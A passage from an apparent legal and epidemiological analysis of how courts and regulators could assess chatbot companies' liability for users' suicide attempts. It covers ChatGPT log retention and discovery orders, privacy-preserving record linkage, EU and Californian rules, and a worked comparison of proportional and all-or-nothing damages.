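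The missing conversations probably differ systematically from those that survive. People may well use temporary chats for the things they most want to hide from a parent or partner. If so, the surviving logs understate how often users talk about suicide.

A copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI interrupted these deletions for a few months. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June, despite OpenAI's objection that it threatened users' privacy. The duty to save new conversations ended in September, but OpenAI said it would keep storing some data dating from April to September 2025. The first eight coordinated suits over ChatGPT happen to allege harm from April 2025 onwards, so their lawyers could ask for this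 material if OpenAI still has it.

Keeping conversation logs longer would help future plaintiffs but reduce everyone else's privacy. European data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and usually lets users have it erased. A company that stored every conversation for ten years in case somebody sued would probably break that law.

### Who can refuse

American law protects a therapist's notes much better than a chatbot's logs. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. The rule covers licensed professionals, so it probably does not protect conversations with a chatbot. People who sue over a mental injury generally give up this protection for the relevant records, so a jury can see both the therapy notes and the chats. Researchers studying a million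 users cannot rely on that waiver, because hardly any of those users have sued. Hospitals can release records for research without each patient's permission, but only if a review board finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that asking everyone is impractical.

Companies can also object that their classifiers, test results and instructions to a model are trade secrets. Judges usually respond by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see them. This works for a trial, but it prevents other scientists from checking the experts' results.

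Before it sues, even a government may only be able to ask for chat records. Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, reports that OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chats of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out the shooting. OpenAI had found the chats alarming enough to review internally and had banned her account, but she opened another. Neither her messages nor ChatGPT's replies are public. The province has sued in San Francisco, where it can ask a judge to order disclosure. In related suits by victims and their families, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, partly because a court there could more easily obtain evidence from local witnesses. That argument is reasonable for police and school records, but the conversations are in OpenAI's systems.

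### Twenty million conversations

The copyright case shows how much a court may order a chatbot company to hand over. OpenAI compresses old conversations, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable. It would have to decompress tens of billions of conversations to find every mention of the New York Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. They picked these from a list of dates and similar details, and OpenAI began removing information that could identify users.

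In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' content and hand over only the matches. Another New York judge had ordered a similar search in a case against Noom, a weight-loss app whose users had discussed their food anxieties with an automated coach.

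OpenAI also argued that removing names does not make people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 unnamed users, and reporters identified one of them from her searches. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked the users or even told them.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found Wang had given privacy enough weight. She had relied on the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting how the lawyers could use the logs. Stein also rejected the proposal to search for relevant conversations first, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs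 in copyright litigation*.

Plaintiffs in a health case would have a better argument for receiving the whole sample. They need the harmless conversations as well as the dangerous ones to calculate a rate, and a keyword search would miss a user who writes only that he cannot go on. OpenAI has said that 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same rate applied to conversations, a sample of 20 million would contain about 10,000 of them. If reviewers read all 10,000 and found that 5% included a reply that broke OpenAI's own rules, the rate among all such conversations would probably be between 4.6% and 5.4%. Judge Wilson wanted this kind of figure for opioid prescriptions in Orange County.

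But the sample could not show what happened to the users, because once OpenAI has removed their identities, nobody can check whether they died or went to hospital. The sample also consists of conversations, not people. If it contains one conversation in every thousand, a person who had 500 will usually not appear in it, and researchers cannot see how anyone's use changed over time. Sampling people would solve the second problem, but if each person had 1,000 conversations, 20 million conversations would cover only 20,000 people, of whom about three would die by suicide in a year.

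### Joining conversations to deaths

A case-control study, the design Doll and Hill used for lung cancer, would make better use of data on this scale. Roughly 9,500 American ChatGPT users are expected to die by suicide in a year, and researchers could compare each one's conversations with those of four similar living users. If each of these 47,500 people had 1,000 conversations, the study would cover about 47.5 million conversations, a little over twice the publishers' sample. If 30% of the living users had been exposed to some feature, such as an older model, the study would almost always detect a 10% increase in suicide risk. A trial would also remove confounding, but it would need more than 23 million people to have a good chance of detecting the same increase.

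Someone has to find out which users have died, but without revealing this to the company or exposing the conversations. One way is hashing, which turns a person's details into a code that is very hard to reverse.

1. The provider and the death registry agree on a secret key and use it to turn each person's name and date of birth into a code. The same details always produce the same code.
2. Each sends its codes to an independent organisation, along with a random study number for each person.
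3. That organisation finds the codes that appear on both lists, adds four living users for each death and sends the provider all the study numbers, without marking which belong to the dead.
4. The provider sends a secure research centre measurements for those users, such as hours of use and model version, and the organisation tells the centre which study numbers are deaths.
5. Researchers analyse the data inside the centre, whose staff check that no table leaving it could identify anyone.

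The secret key is essential because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. Without it, anyone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and look up the owner of each code. The provider could still guess that some of the accounts that were no longer used belonged to people who had died. The provider would also be producing measurements that might be used against it, so independent reviewers would need to check some of those measurements against the conversations.

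Matching also produces errors. "Jon" and "John" have different codes, and some people give a chatbot a false name or age. If the process misses a fifth of deaths in every group, the relative risk (RR) stays the same but the total is a fifth too low. False matches reduce the RR. If the true rates are 12 and 10 deaths per 100,000 and false matches add five to each, the RR falls from 1.2 to 1.13.

Asking for consent protects users but may bias the result. Suppose 24 in every 10,000 heavy users suffer an injury, compared with 20 in every 10,000 light users. If half of everyone except the injured heavy users agrees to take part, the result depends on how many of the injured heavy users agree.

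| Injured heavy users who agree | RR found (true RR 1.2) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.20 |
| 60% | 1.44 |

A company could avoid this problem by asking everyone when they open an account. The people who agreed might still differ from those who refused, but their decision could not depend on an injury they had not yet suffered.

A secure centre would also be fairer to defendants. In 2018 Canada's Supreme Court refused to make British Columbia give its health databases to Philip Morris International, even with the names removed. In a secure centre, a company's experts could test a state's calculations without taking the data away.

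### What companies have to report or share

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, will require companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027. They must say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data without personal information.

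The number of referrals will be a poor measure of how many people are in danger. If every suggestion to seek help that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine had been a crisis referral, he would have added as many to the total as 100 people who each received one. The law also does not require companies to report how many users they have. A company whose classifier missed more people in danger would report fewer referrals.

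European researchers may be able to get more data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request private data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks that include serious harm to mental wellbeing. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that ChatGPT was added to this group on 31 August 2026 and had until the end of November to comply.

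The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the resulting duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users and accounts for only part of the chatbot's use. A night-long conversation about death that never triggers a web search may therefore fall outside Article 40 of the Act. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU are outside it too. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results, so a plaintiff's paid expert could not apply for the data but could cite a study based on it.

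The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025). The FTC can require companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm, but it keeps much of what they submit confidential. Its inquiries can also take years. It questioned social media and video companies about their use of personal data in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

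### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes it riskier for a company to withhold evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products launched after 9 December and kept the old law only for those launched before that date, so neither law covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this.

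Each member state has to pass its own version of the Directive by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five, including Spain and Greece, with no visible progress. Germany passed its law in October. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, a user cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can.

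The Directive treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, which settles in Europe a point that OpenAI disputes in California. The new law can also cover an older chatbot if an update raises its risk and changes it in a way the company's original risk assessment did not foresee. But the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and a company could argue that a chatbot's replies are information, like the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The obvious counterargument is that a chatbot generates its advice for each user, so a bad reply results from how the software works.

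Claimants can recover damages for medically recognised harm to their psychological health. Depression or psychosis would qualify, but loneliness would not, and dependency might not without a diagnosis.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile a new document, such as a count of how often one version of its model encouraged self-harm. Trade secrets are a reason for the court to restrict who sees the evidence, but *Product Liability / Product Compliance*, a guide by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, describes them as an exception to disclosure. If German courts applied the exception broadly, the right to disclosure would be much weaker there.

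Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations.

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| That the defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
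| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely |

A company that hides its logs therefore risks a finding that its chatbot was defective, but the claimant still has to establish causation. The second presumption depends mainly on similar cases, and courts have decided hardly any about chatbots. The third is more promising, because the preamble cites machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult. The Directive does not specify what probability counts as "likely".

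The company can rebut every presumption. It could show that the user's illness began before the first conversation, or argue that proof is not excessively difficult when a full transcript exists. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A court can reduce the damages for the user's own fault, but not for another person's contribution to the harm. A safer update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective, so European claimants could not rely on OpenAI's October 2025 improvements alone.

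The Directive compensates individuals, although an organisation may sue on behalf of many of them and an insurer may take over a claim it has paid. It gives a government no way to recover the cost of harm to a whole population. EU lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to revive a separate AI liability proposal, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

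### When the log no longer exists

In American federal courts, the consequences of missing evidence depend mainly on why it is missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and cannot replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent, so gross carelessness is not enough.

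A court applied this rule to Google in the antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Google had let employees use internal chats that were deleted after 24 hours, even after it had a duty to save them. The judge told the jury that it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won in 2023.

A company must keep evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI has expected suits over suicides since at least August 2025, but that does not oblige it to keep every user's conversations. California's courts, which are hearing the coordinated cases, generally cannot punish a company for records lost through the routine, good-faith operation of its computer systems.

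An older California case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), went further in helping plaintiffs. A father and son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. If a law required chatbot companies to record dangerous conversations and one of them did not, a court might likewise make that company disprove causation.

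| What happened to the log | US federal court | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it and defies an order to produce it | The judge can treat disputed facts as proved, or even decide the case against the company | The court presumes a defect |
| The company erased it to keep it from the claimant | The jury may presume it was unfavourable | Unclear, because the duty covers only evidence the company has |
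| The company carelessly lost it after it should have saved it | Measures to repair the disadvantage | Unclear for the same reason |
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone expected a suit | No sanction, so the plaintiff usually bears the loss | The claimant may argue that proof is now excessively difficult |
| The product could not keep logs that the law required | Depends on state law | The court presumes a defect |

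A claim about a whole population depends much less on any one log. A court could order a company to save the full histories of a random 1% of its users, including chats they deleted, and let it delete other users' chats as usual. For ChatGPT in the United States, that would be about 677,000 people. At the national rate, about 95 of them would die by suicide in a year. That is too few to detect a small effect on deaths, but the histories would show how dangerous conversations develop over months.

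## One claim worked through every rule

The cases over cigarettes, DES, lead paint, opioids and social media differed in their evidence as well as their rules, so their results are hard to compare. Applying each rule to the same facts makes the comparison easier.

In an invented state, a million people use chatbots. Without chatbots, 5,000 of them a year would make a suicide attempt that needed hospital treatment. With chatbots, 6,000 do, so the relative risk (RR) is 1.2 and chatbots account for 1,000 extra attempts a year. Each attempt costs the state $20,000 in care and costs the person who made it $60,000 in lost earnings and suffering. Chatbots therefore cost the state $20 million a year and their users $60 million. Three companies account for 60%, 30% and 10% of chatbot use. Suppose for now that these figures are correct and that the companies' misconduct caused all 1,000 extra attempts.

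### What each rule would award

Each of the 6,000 people has a one in six chance of having been injured by a chatbot. If they sue one by one with only the statistics as evidence, they all lose under the doubling rule.

A plaintiff can raise the probability of causation above one in six by ruling out other causes. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes account for half the cases that occur without the exposure. A plaintiff without those genes might win with an RR above 1.5. At an RR of 1.2, a plaintiff would have to rule out causes that account for more than four fifths of the attempts that happen without chatbots. That is hardly possible for suicide attempts, which often have several causes.

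A plaintiff with a damning transcript may do better. Suppose a chatbot had encouraged self-harm in its conversations with 300 of the 1,000 people whose attempts chatbots caused, and with 100 of the other 5,000. There is then a 75% chance that a chatbot caused the attempt of a plaintiff with such a transcript, so the plaintiff can win. If all 400 won, the companies would pay $24 million, and the other 700 people whose attempts chatbots caused would get nothing. But people in distress may be more likely to prompt such replies. If 500 of the other 5,000 had received one, the chance would be 300 in 800, or 37.5%, and the same transcript would no longer be enough. A jury would rarely know these numbers, so it would have to judge from the conversation itself.

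*The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (Rosenberg, 1984) proposed holding makers of toxic products liable for the proportion of all injuries that their products cause. Under this rule, each of the 6,000 people would receive a sixth of $60,000, or $10,000, and the companies would pay $60 million in total. Judge Weinstein suggested much the same for the Agent Orange veterans that year. Rosenberg also wanted courts to hear such claims as class actions, set damages from a schedule instead of assessing each person's loss, and order defendants to pay into insurance funds.

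The money could be spread even more widely. Rosenberg (1996), in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, considers claims by people who faced a wrongful risk, whether or not it injured them. Chatbots gave each of the million users an extra one in a thousand chance of losing $60,000, so each user's claim is worth $60 and the total is again $60 million.

Courts have mostly resisted proportional liability. In 2011, Green and colleagues knew of no American court that had set damages by the probability of causation in a toxic substance case. The Israeli Supreme Court also rejected proportional liability as a general rule in *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul*. According to Versa's English summary, the court's president feared that liability would keep expanding at the public's expense. But she accepted an exception for "recurring distortion", where the usual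 standard of proof achieves neither justice between the parties nor deterrence. The invented claim seems to fit this exception well, because the same companies would defeat thousands of similar claims every year.

English courts have gone further in some cases. *Indeterminate Causation and Apportionment of Damages* discusses *Holtby* and *Allen*, in which the Court of Appeal made defendants pay for their statistical share of an injury. The injuries were asbestos disease and hand damage from vibrating tools. An employer can cause part of such an injury because both get worse with exposure, but a chatbot company cannot cause a sixth of a suicide attempt in that sense.

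The state's own claim is simpler. The state spent $120 million treating the 6,000 people, and it would claim a sixth of that, or $20 million. Under a law like British Columbia's tobacco act, it could recover this sum without naming any patients. If the sum were divided by market share, the companies would owe $12 million, $6 million and $2 million. They might also owe damages to users, because the state and the users suffered separate losses. Without such a law, a court might reject the state's claim as too indirect, as a federal appeals court did with union health funds' claims against tobacco companies.

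If the state sues for public nuisance instead, the judge will start from the cost of a remedy. Suppose a five-year programme of crisis care costs $150 million. This need not match the state's extra hospital costs over those years, which would be $100 million. In the New Mexico case against Meta, the judge wrote that he wanted to address existing harms and prevent future ones, according to MLex's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026). A judge who thought the programme would mostly treat people who had not been harmed by chatbots might make the companies pay only a sixth of its cost, or $25 million.

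Penalties for deception depend on the number of violations, whether or not chatbots caused any suicide attempts. If a jury finds that the companies misled 10,000 users about safety and the penalty is $5,000 per user, the companies owe $50 million.

### When the evidence changes

The table recalculates these amounts under different assumptions. In the fourth column, the vulnerable tenth of users would have had the same rate of attempts as everyone else if there had been no chatbots. In the last column, chatbots still cause 1,000 attempts but prevent 400 others, which lowers the RR to 1.12.

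| Rule | RR 1.2 for everyone | RR 1.02 for everyone | RR 3 for a vulnerable tenth, 1 for the rest | 1,000 attempts caused, 400 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suits using statistics alone | $0 | $0 | $90 million | $0 |
| Proportional liability to users | $60 million | $6 million | $60 million | $36 million |
| Recovery of the state's costs | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million | $12 million |
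| Largest company's share of those costs | $12 million | $1.2 million | $12 million | $7.2 million |
| Nuisance fund | $150 million | $150 million or nothing | $150 million | $150 million |
| Deception penalties | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

At an RR of 1.02, chatbots cause 100 attempts a year. The state would struggle to prove these, because Weinstein's rough test for chance requires an excess of about 141. A judge in a nuisance case might also consider the companies' contribution too trivial to count. But if the judge found them liable on other evidence, the fund might be just as large.

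The New Mexico First Judicial District Court judgment includes evidence of this other kind. A state epidemiologist reported that 27.8% of child suicide deaths in New Mexico between 2020 and 2022 involved concerns about social media or technology. A concern can be involved in a death without causing it, so a similar count in the invented state would include many attempts that would have happened anyway, and it might be just as high at an RR of 1.02 as at 1.2.

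If the harm is concentrated in a vulnerable tenth of users, the total is unchanged, but the 1,500 people in that group who attempt suicide can all meet the doubling rule in individual suits and collect $60,000 each. This works only if a court can tell who belongs to the group. If it cannot, the chance that the chatbot caused the attempt is again one in six for each of the 6,000 people.

Vulnerable people would probably make more attempts even without chatbots. If they would have made 1,500 of the original 5,000, an RR of 3 raises their number to 4,500. That is an excess of 3,000 attempts, which raises the state's loss from $20 million to $60 million. The state therefore needs to know how much chatbots raise vulnerable users' risk and how high that risk was without them.

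Dividing damages by market share can badly misallocate them. Suppose the vulnerable users are exactly the customers of the smallest company, which runs a companion app. That company caused the whole $20 million loss but pays only $2 million, while the largest company pays $12 million for harm it did not cause. The largest company should be able to defend itself by showing that its users have an RR of 1, but it would need a separate study to do so.

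In the last column, chatbots still injure 1,000 people, but RR measures only net harm, so proportional liability gives the companies credit for helping other users. Green and colleagues note that using RR to judge one person's case assumes, among other things, that there are no such protective effects. The credit is awkward if the aim is to compensate victims, but it makes more sense in the state's claim, because the state's hospital bill is $8 million lower. In New Mexico, the judge recognised the benefits of Meta's platforms but treated them as a reason to limit his orders, not as a defence to liability.

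Now suppose a study estimates an RR of 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. Hospital records show the 6,000 attempts, so the uncertainty is about how many would have happened without chatbots. At an RR of 1.5, chatbots caused 2,000 of them and cost the state $40 million. At an RR of 0.9, about 6,670 attempts would have happened without chatbots, so chatbots prevented about 670 and saved the state roughly $13 million.

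A court might find that the state has not proved any harm because the interval includes 1. That would eliminate every award except the deception penalties, unless other evidence supported one. But Green and colleagues warn that lawyers and judges often confuse statistical significance with the legal standard of proof. If chance were the only possible source of error and the court had no prior view about the RR, it could put the probability that chatbots increased attempts at about 90%. It might then award the state the best estimate of $20 million, or choose a lower figure, as the Quebec judge did when he halved an expert's estimate of emphysema cases. The interval does not account for confounding, though, and that could easily matter more than chance.

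### Making companies pay for the harm they do

The main argument for proportional and aggregate rules is deterrence. Suppose a safeguard would cost the companies $15 million a year and prevent 500 of the 1,000 extra attempts. It would save users $30 million and the state $10 million, far more than it would cost. If users have only statistics and must sue one by one, the companies pay them nothing with or without the safeguard. Under proportional liability, the safeguard would cut what the companies owe users by $30 million, so buying it would save the companies money.

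Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, proved a general version of this result. In his model, a company should face expected liability equal to the losses it causes. Let p be the probability that it causes an accident, n the probability that something else does, and L the loss. If the origin of every accident is uncertain, the probability that the company caused any given one is p/(p + n). A company that pays this fraction of the loss each time expects to pay:

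(p + n) × p/(p + n) × L = pL

That is exactly the harm it does. In the invented state, p is 0.001 and n is 0.005 for each user, and pL is the $60 each user would receive under Rosenberg's risk-based claim.

A threshold of 50% can also make companies too careful. Suppose the RR is 2.1, so there are 10,500 attempts and everyone can win. The companies owe $630 million, although they caused only $330 million of harm. A safeguard that lowered the RR to 1.9 would prevent $60 million of harm but reduce their liability to zero. They would therefore have a reason to spend ten times what it was worth.

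Uncertainty about which company caused an injury can let all of them escape liability. If the RR were 3 and nobody could tell which company's chatbot a person had used, the chance that the largest company caused a given attempt would be 60% of two thirds, or 40%. None of the three companies would be liable under the usual rule, even though one of them probably caused the injury. Shavell regarded market-share liability as an approximate solution.

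His result depends on courts knowing the probabilities. If the true RR were 1 and a court believed it was 1.2, the companies would pay $60 million a year for harm they did not cause. The incentive also fails if courts keep using an official estimate based on last year's model, because a company then will not gain by making this year's chatbot safer.

Rules that ignore the RR give companies different incentives. Deception penalties discourage false claims about safety, but a company can avoid them by making no safety claims, without changing its chatbot. A judge in a nuisance case can order a safeguard directly, which may work faster than any payment if the judge picks the right safeguard.

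In *Damned Causation*, Gentry (2022) also worries that rigid rules about statistics can leave whole categories of injury without compensation. The invented attempts are one such category. But she thinks some of the partial remedies courts have tried, such as paying for a lost chance, worsen courts' misunderstanding of probability. In the invented state, 1,000 people lost $60,000 each because of chatbots. A court that paid each of the 6,000 people $10,000 might say that each had suffered a $10,000 injury, when none of them had.

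The case for proportional liability also depends on why the facts are uncertain. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* argues that economists should support it when the parties are as uncertain as the court, but prefer an all-or-nothing rule when the parties know something they cannot prove. Neither the companies nor the 6,000 people know whose attempts chatbots caused, so proportional liability is suitable there. It is much less suitable for a dispute over what a chatbot wrote in a deleted conversation, because the user may remember.

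### Objections to paying by probability

Under proportional liability, $50 million of the $60 million goes to people whom chatbots did not injure. The usual rule produces a smaller total error. Victims receive nothing under it, so 1,000 people are underpaid by $60,000 each, a total of $60 million. Proportional liability underpays the same people by $50,000 each and overpays 5,000 others by $10,000 each, a total of $100 million. The legal scholar David Kaye showed that the usual rule minimises errors of this kind in general.

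Shavell replied that errors matter only because of their consequences, such as leaving a victim without help or a dangerous product unchanged. This is persuasive about deterrence, which depends on the total the companies pay, but less so about compensation, because the money given to 5,000 uninjured people could have paid for treatment or prevention. A court could avoid most of this objection by putting the $60 million into a fund for people at risk, but victims would then have no claim to individual payments.

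The victims also receive only a sixth of their losses. Those with weak evidence would otherwise receive nothing, but those with strong evidence could recover in full. In *Proportional Liability*, Makdisi proposes replacing proof of actual causation with damages proportional to the probability of causation. Under that rule, someone with a 75% chance of being a victim would receive $45,000 instead of $60,000.

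Letting such people sue separately would solve this problem, but the companies would then pay for more harm than they caused. If the 400 people with damning transcripts win in full, they receive $24 million. The remaining 5,600 include 700 victims, so the right payment falls from $10,000 to $7,500 each. If it stayed at $10,000, the companies would pay $80 million in total for $60 million of harm. Lowering it would reduce the total to $66 million, which is still $6 million too high because 100 of the 400 winners were not victims.

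Bregant and Dillof's *Fairness and Uncertainty in Torts* compares proportional recovery with comparative fault, an earlier change in which American courts gave up all-or-nothing awards and let injured people who were partly to blame recover part of their damages. But the version of proportional recovery it discusses would reduce damages for doubt about every part of a claim. If there were also a 50% chance that the chatbot was not defective, each of the 6,000 people would get $5,000.

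Companies object that they lose the chance to use facts about individual users in their defense. One user may have attempted suicide several times before chatbots existed, and another may have opened an account and never used it. In a claim for a total, these facts should already affect the RR, because a sound study compares users with similar non-users. The companies can challenge the study or check a sample of its records. Shavell added that the principle against punishing someone for a harm they probably did not cause matters less when the defendant is a large firm and the sanction is money. That is reasonable if the total is right, but it is a poor answer to a company that disputes the total and cannot get the data to test it.

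Proportional liability would also be expensive to administer. Shavell expected it to produce more suits, more trials and longer ones, since the exact probability would affect every award. If each of the 6,000 claims cost the two sides a combined $15,000 to litigate, the legal costs would be $90 million, more than the damages. Rosenberg's class actions and damage schedules are therefore essential to his proposal.

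Michael Green, who co-wrote the judges' guide to epidemiology, has made a more serious objection, which the guide mentions in a note. He argues that epidemiology is too imprecise to measure small increases in risk, so studies that find an RR below 2 should generally not be enough to prove that a product causes harm at all. If he is right, courts would have little reliable evidence for applying proportional liability in the cases where injured people most need it. The best reply is that his concern is much weaker for randomised experiments.

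Gifford (2006) objects that judges who dispense with individual causation borrow an idea from workers' compensation without adopting its limits on who can claim and for what. Without similar limits, a court that made chatbot companies pay at an RR of 1.02 would have trouble explaining why makers of sad films or dating apps should not pay too. A legislature could set the limits, as British Columbia's did for tobacco, but a judge could do so only case by case.

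Existing schemes for nuclear workers show what such limits look like. CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* gives the official American formula, the attributable fraction. British Nuclear Fuels and its trade unions set up a compensation scheme in 1982, after slow and costly lawsuits. According to the Central Trade Union Committee's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), the scheme uses a worker's recorded radiation dose to estimate the probability that radiation caused the cancer, and payments usually rise with that probability. It excludes cancers that lack convincing epidemiological evidence of a link with radiation.

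A similar scheme for chatbots would need a measure of dose, good evidence of how risk rises with dose, and a minimum probability of causation for payment. The British scheme pays nothing below 20%, which corresponds to an RR of 1.25, so all 6,000 people in the invented state would narrowly miss payment.
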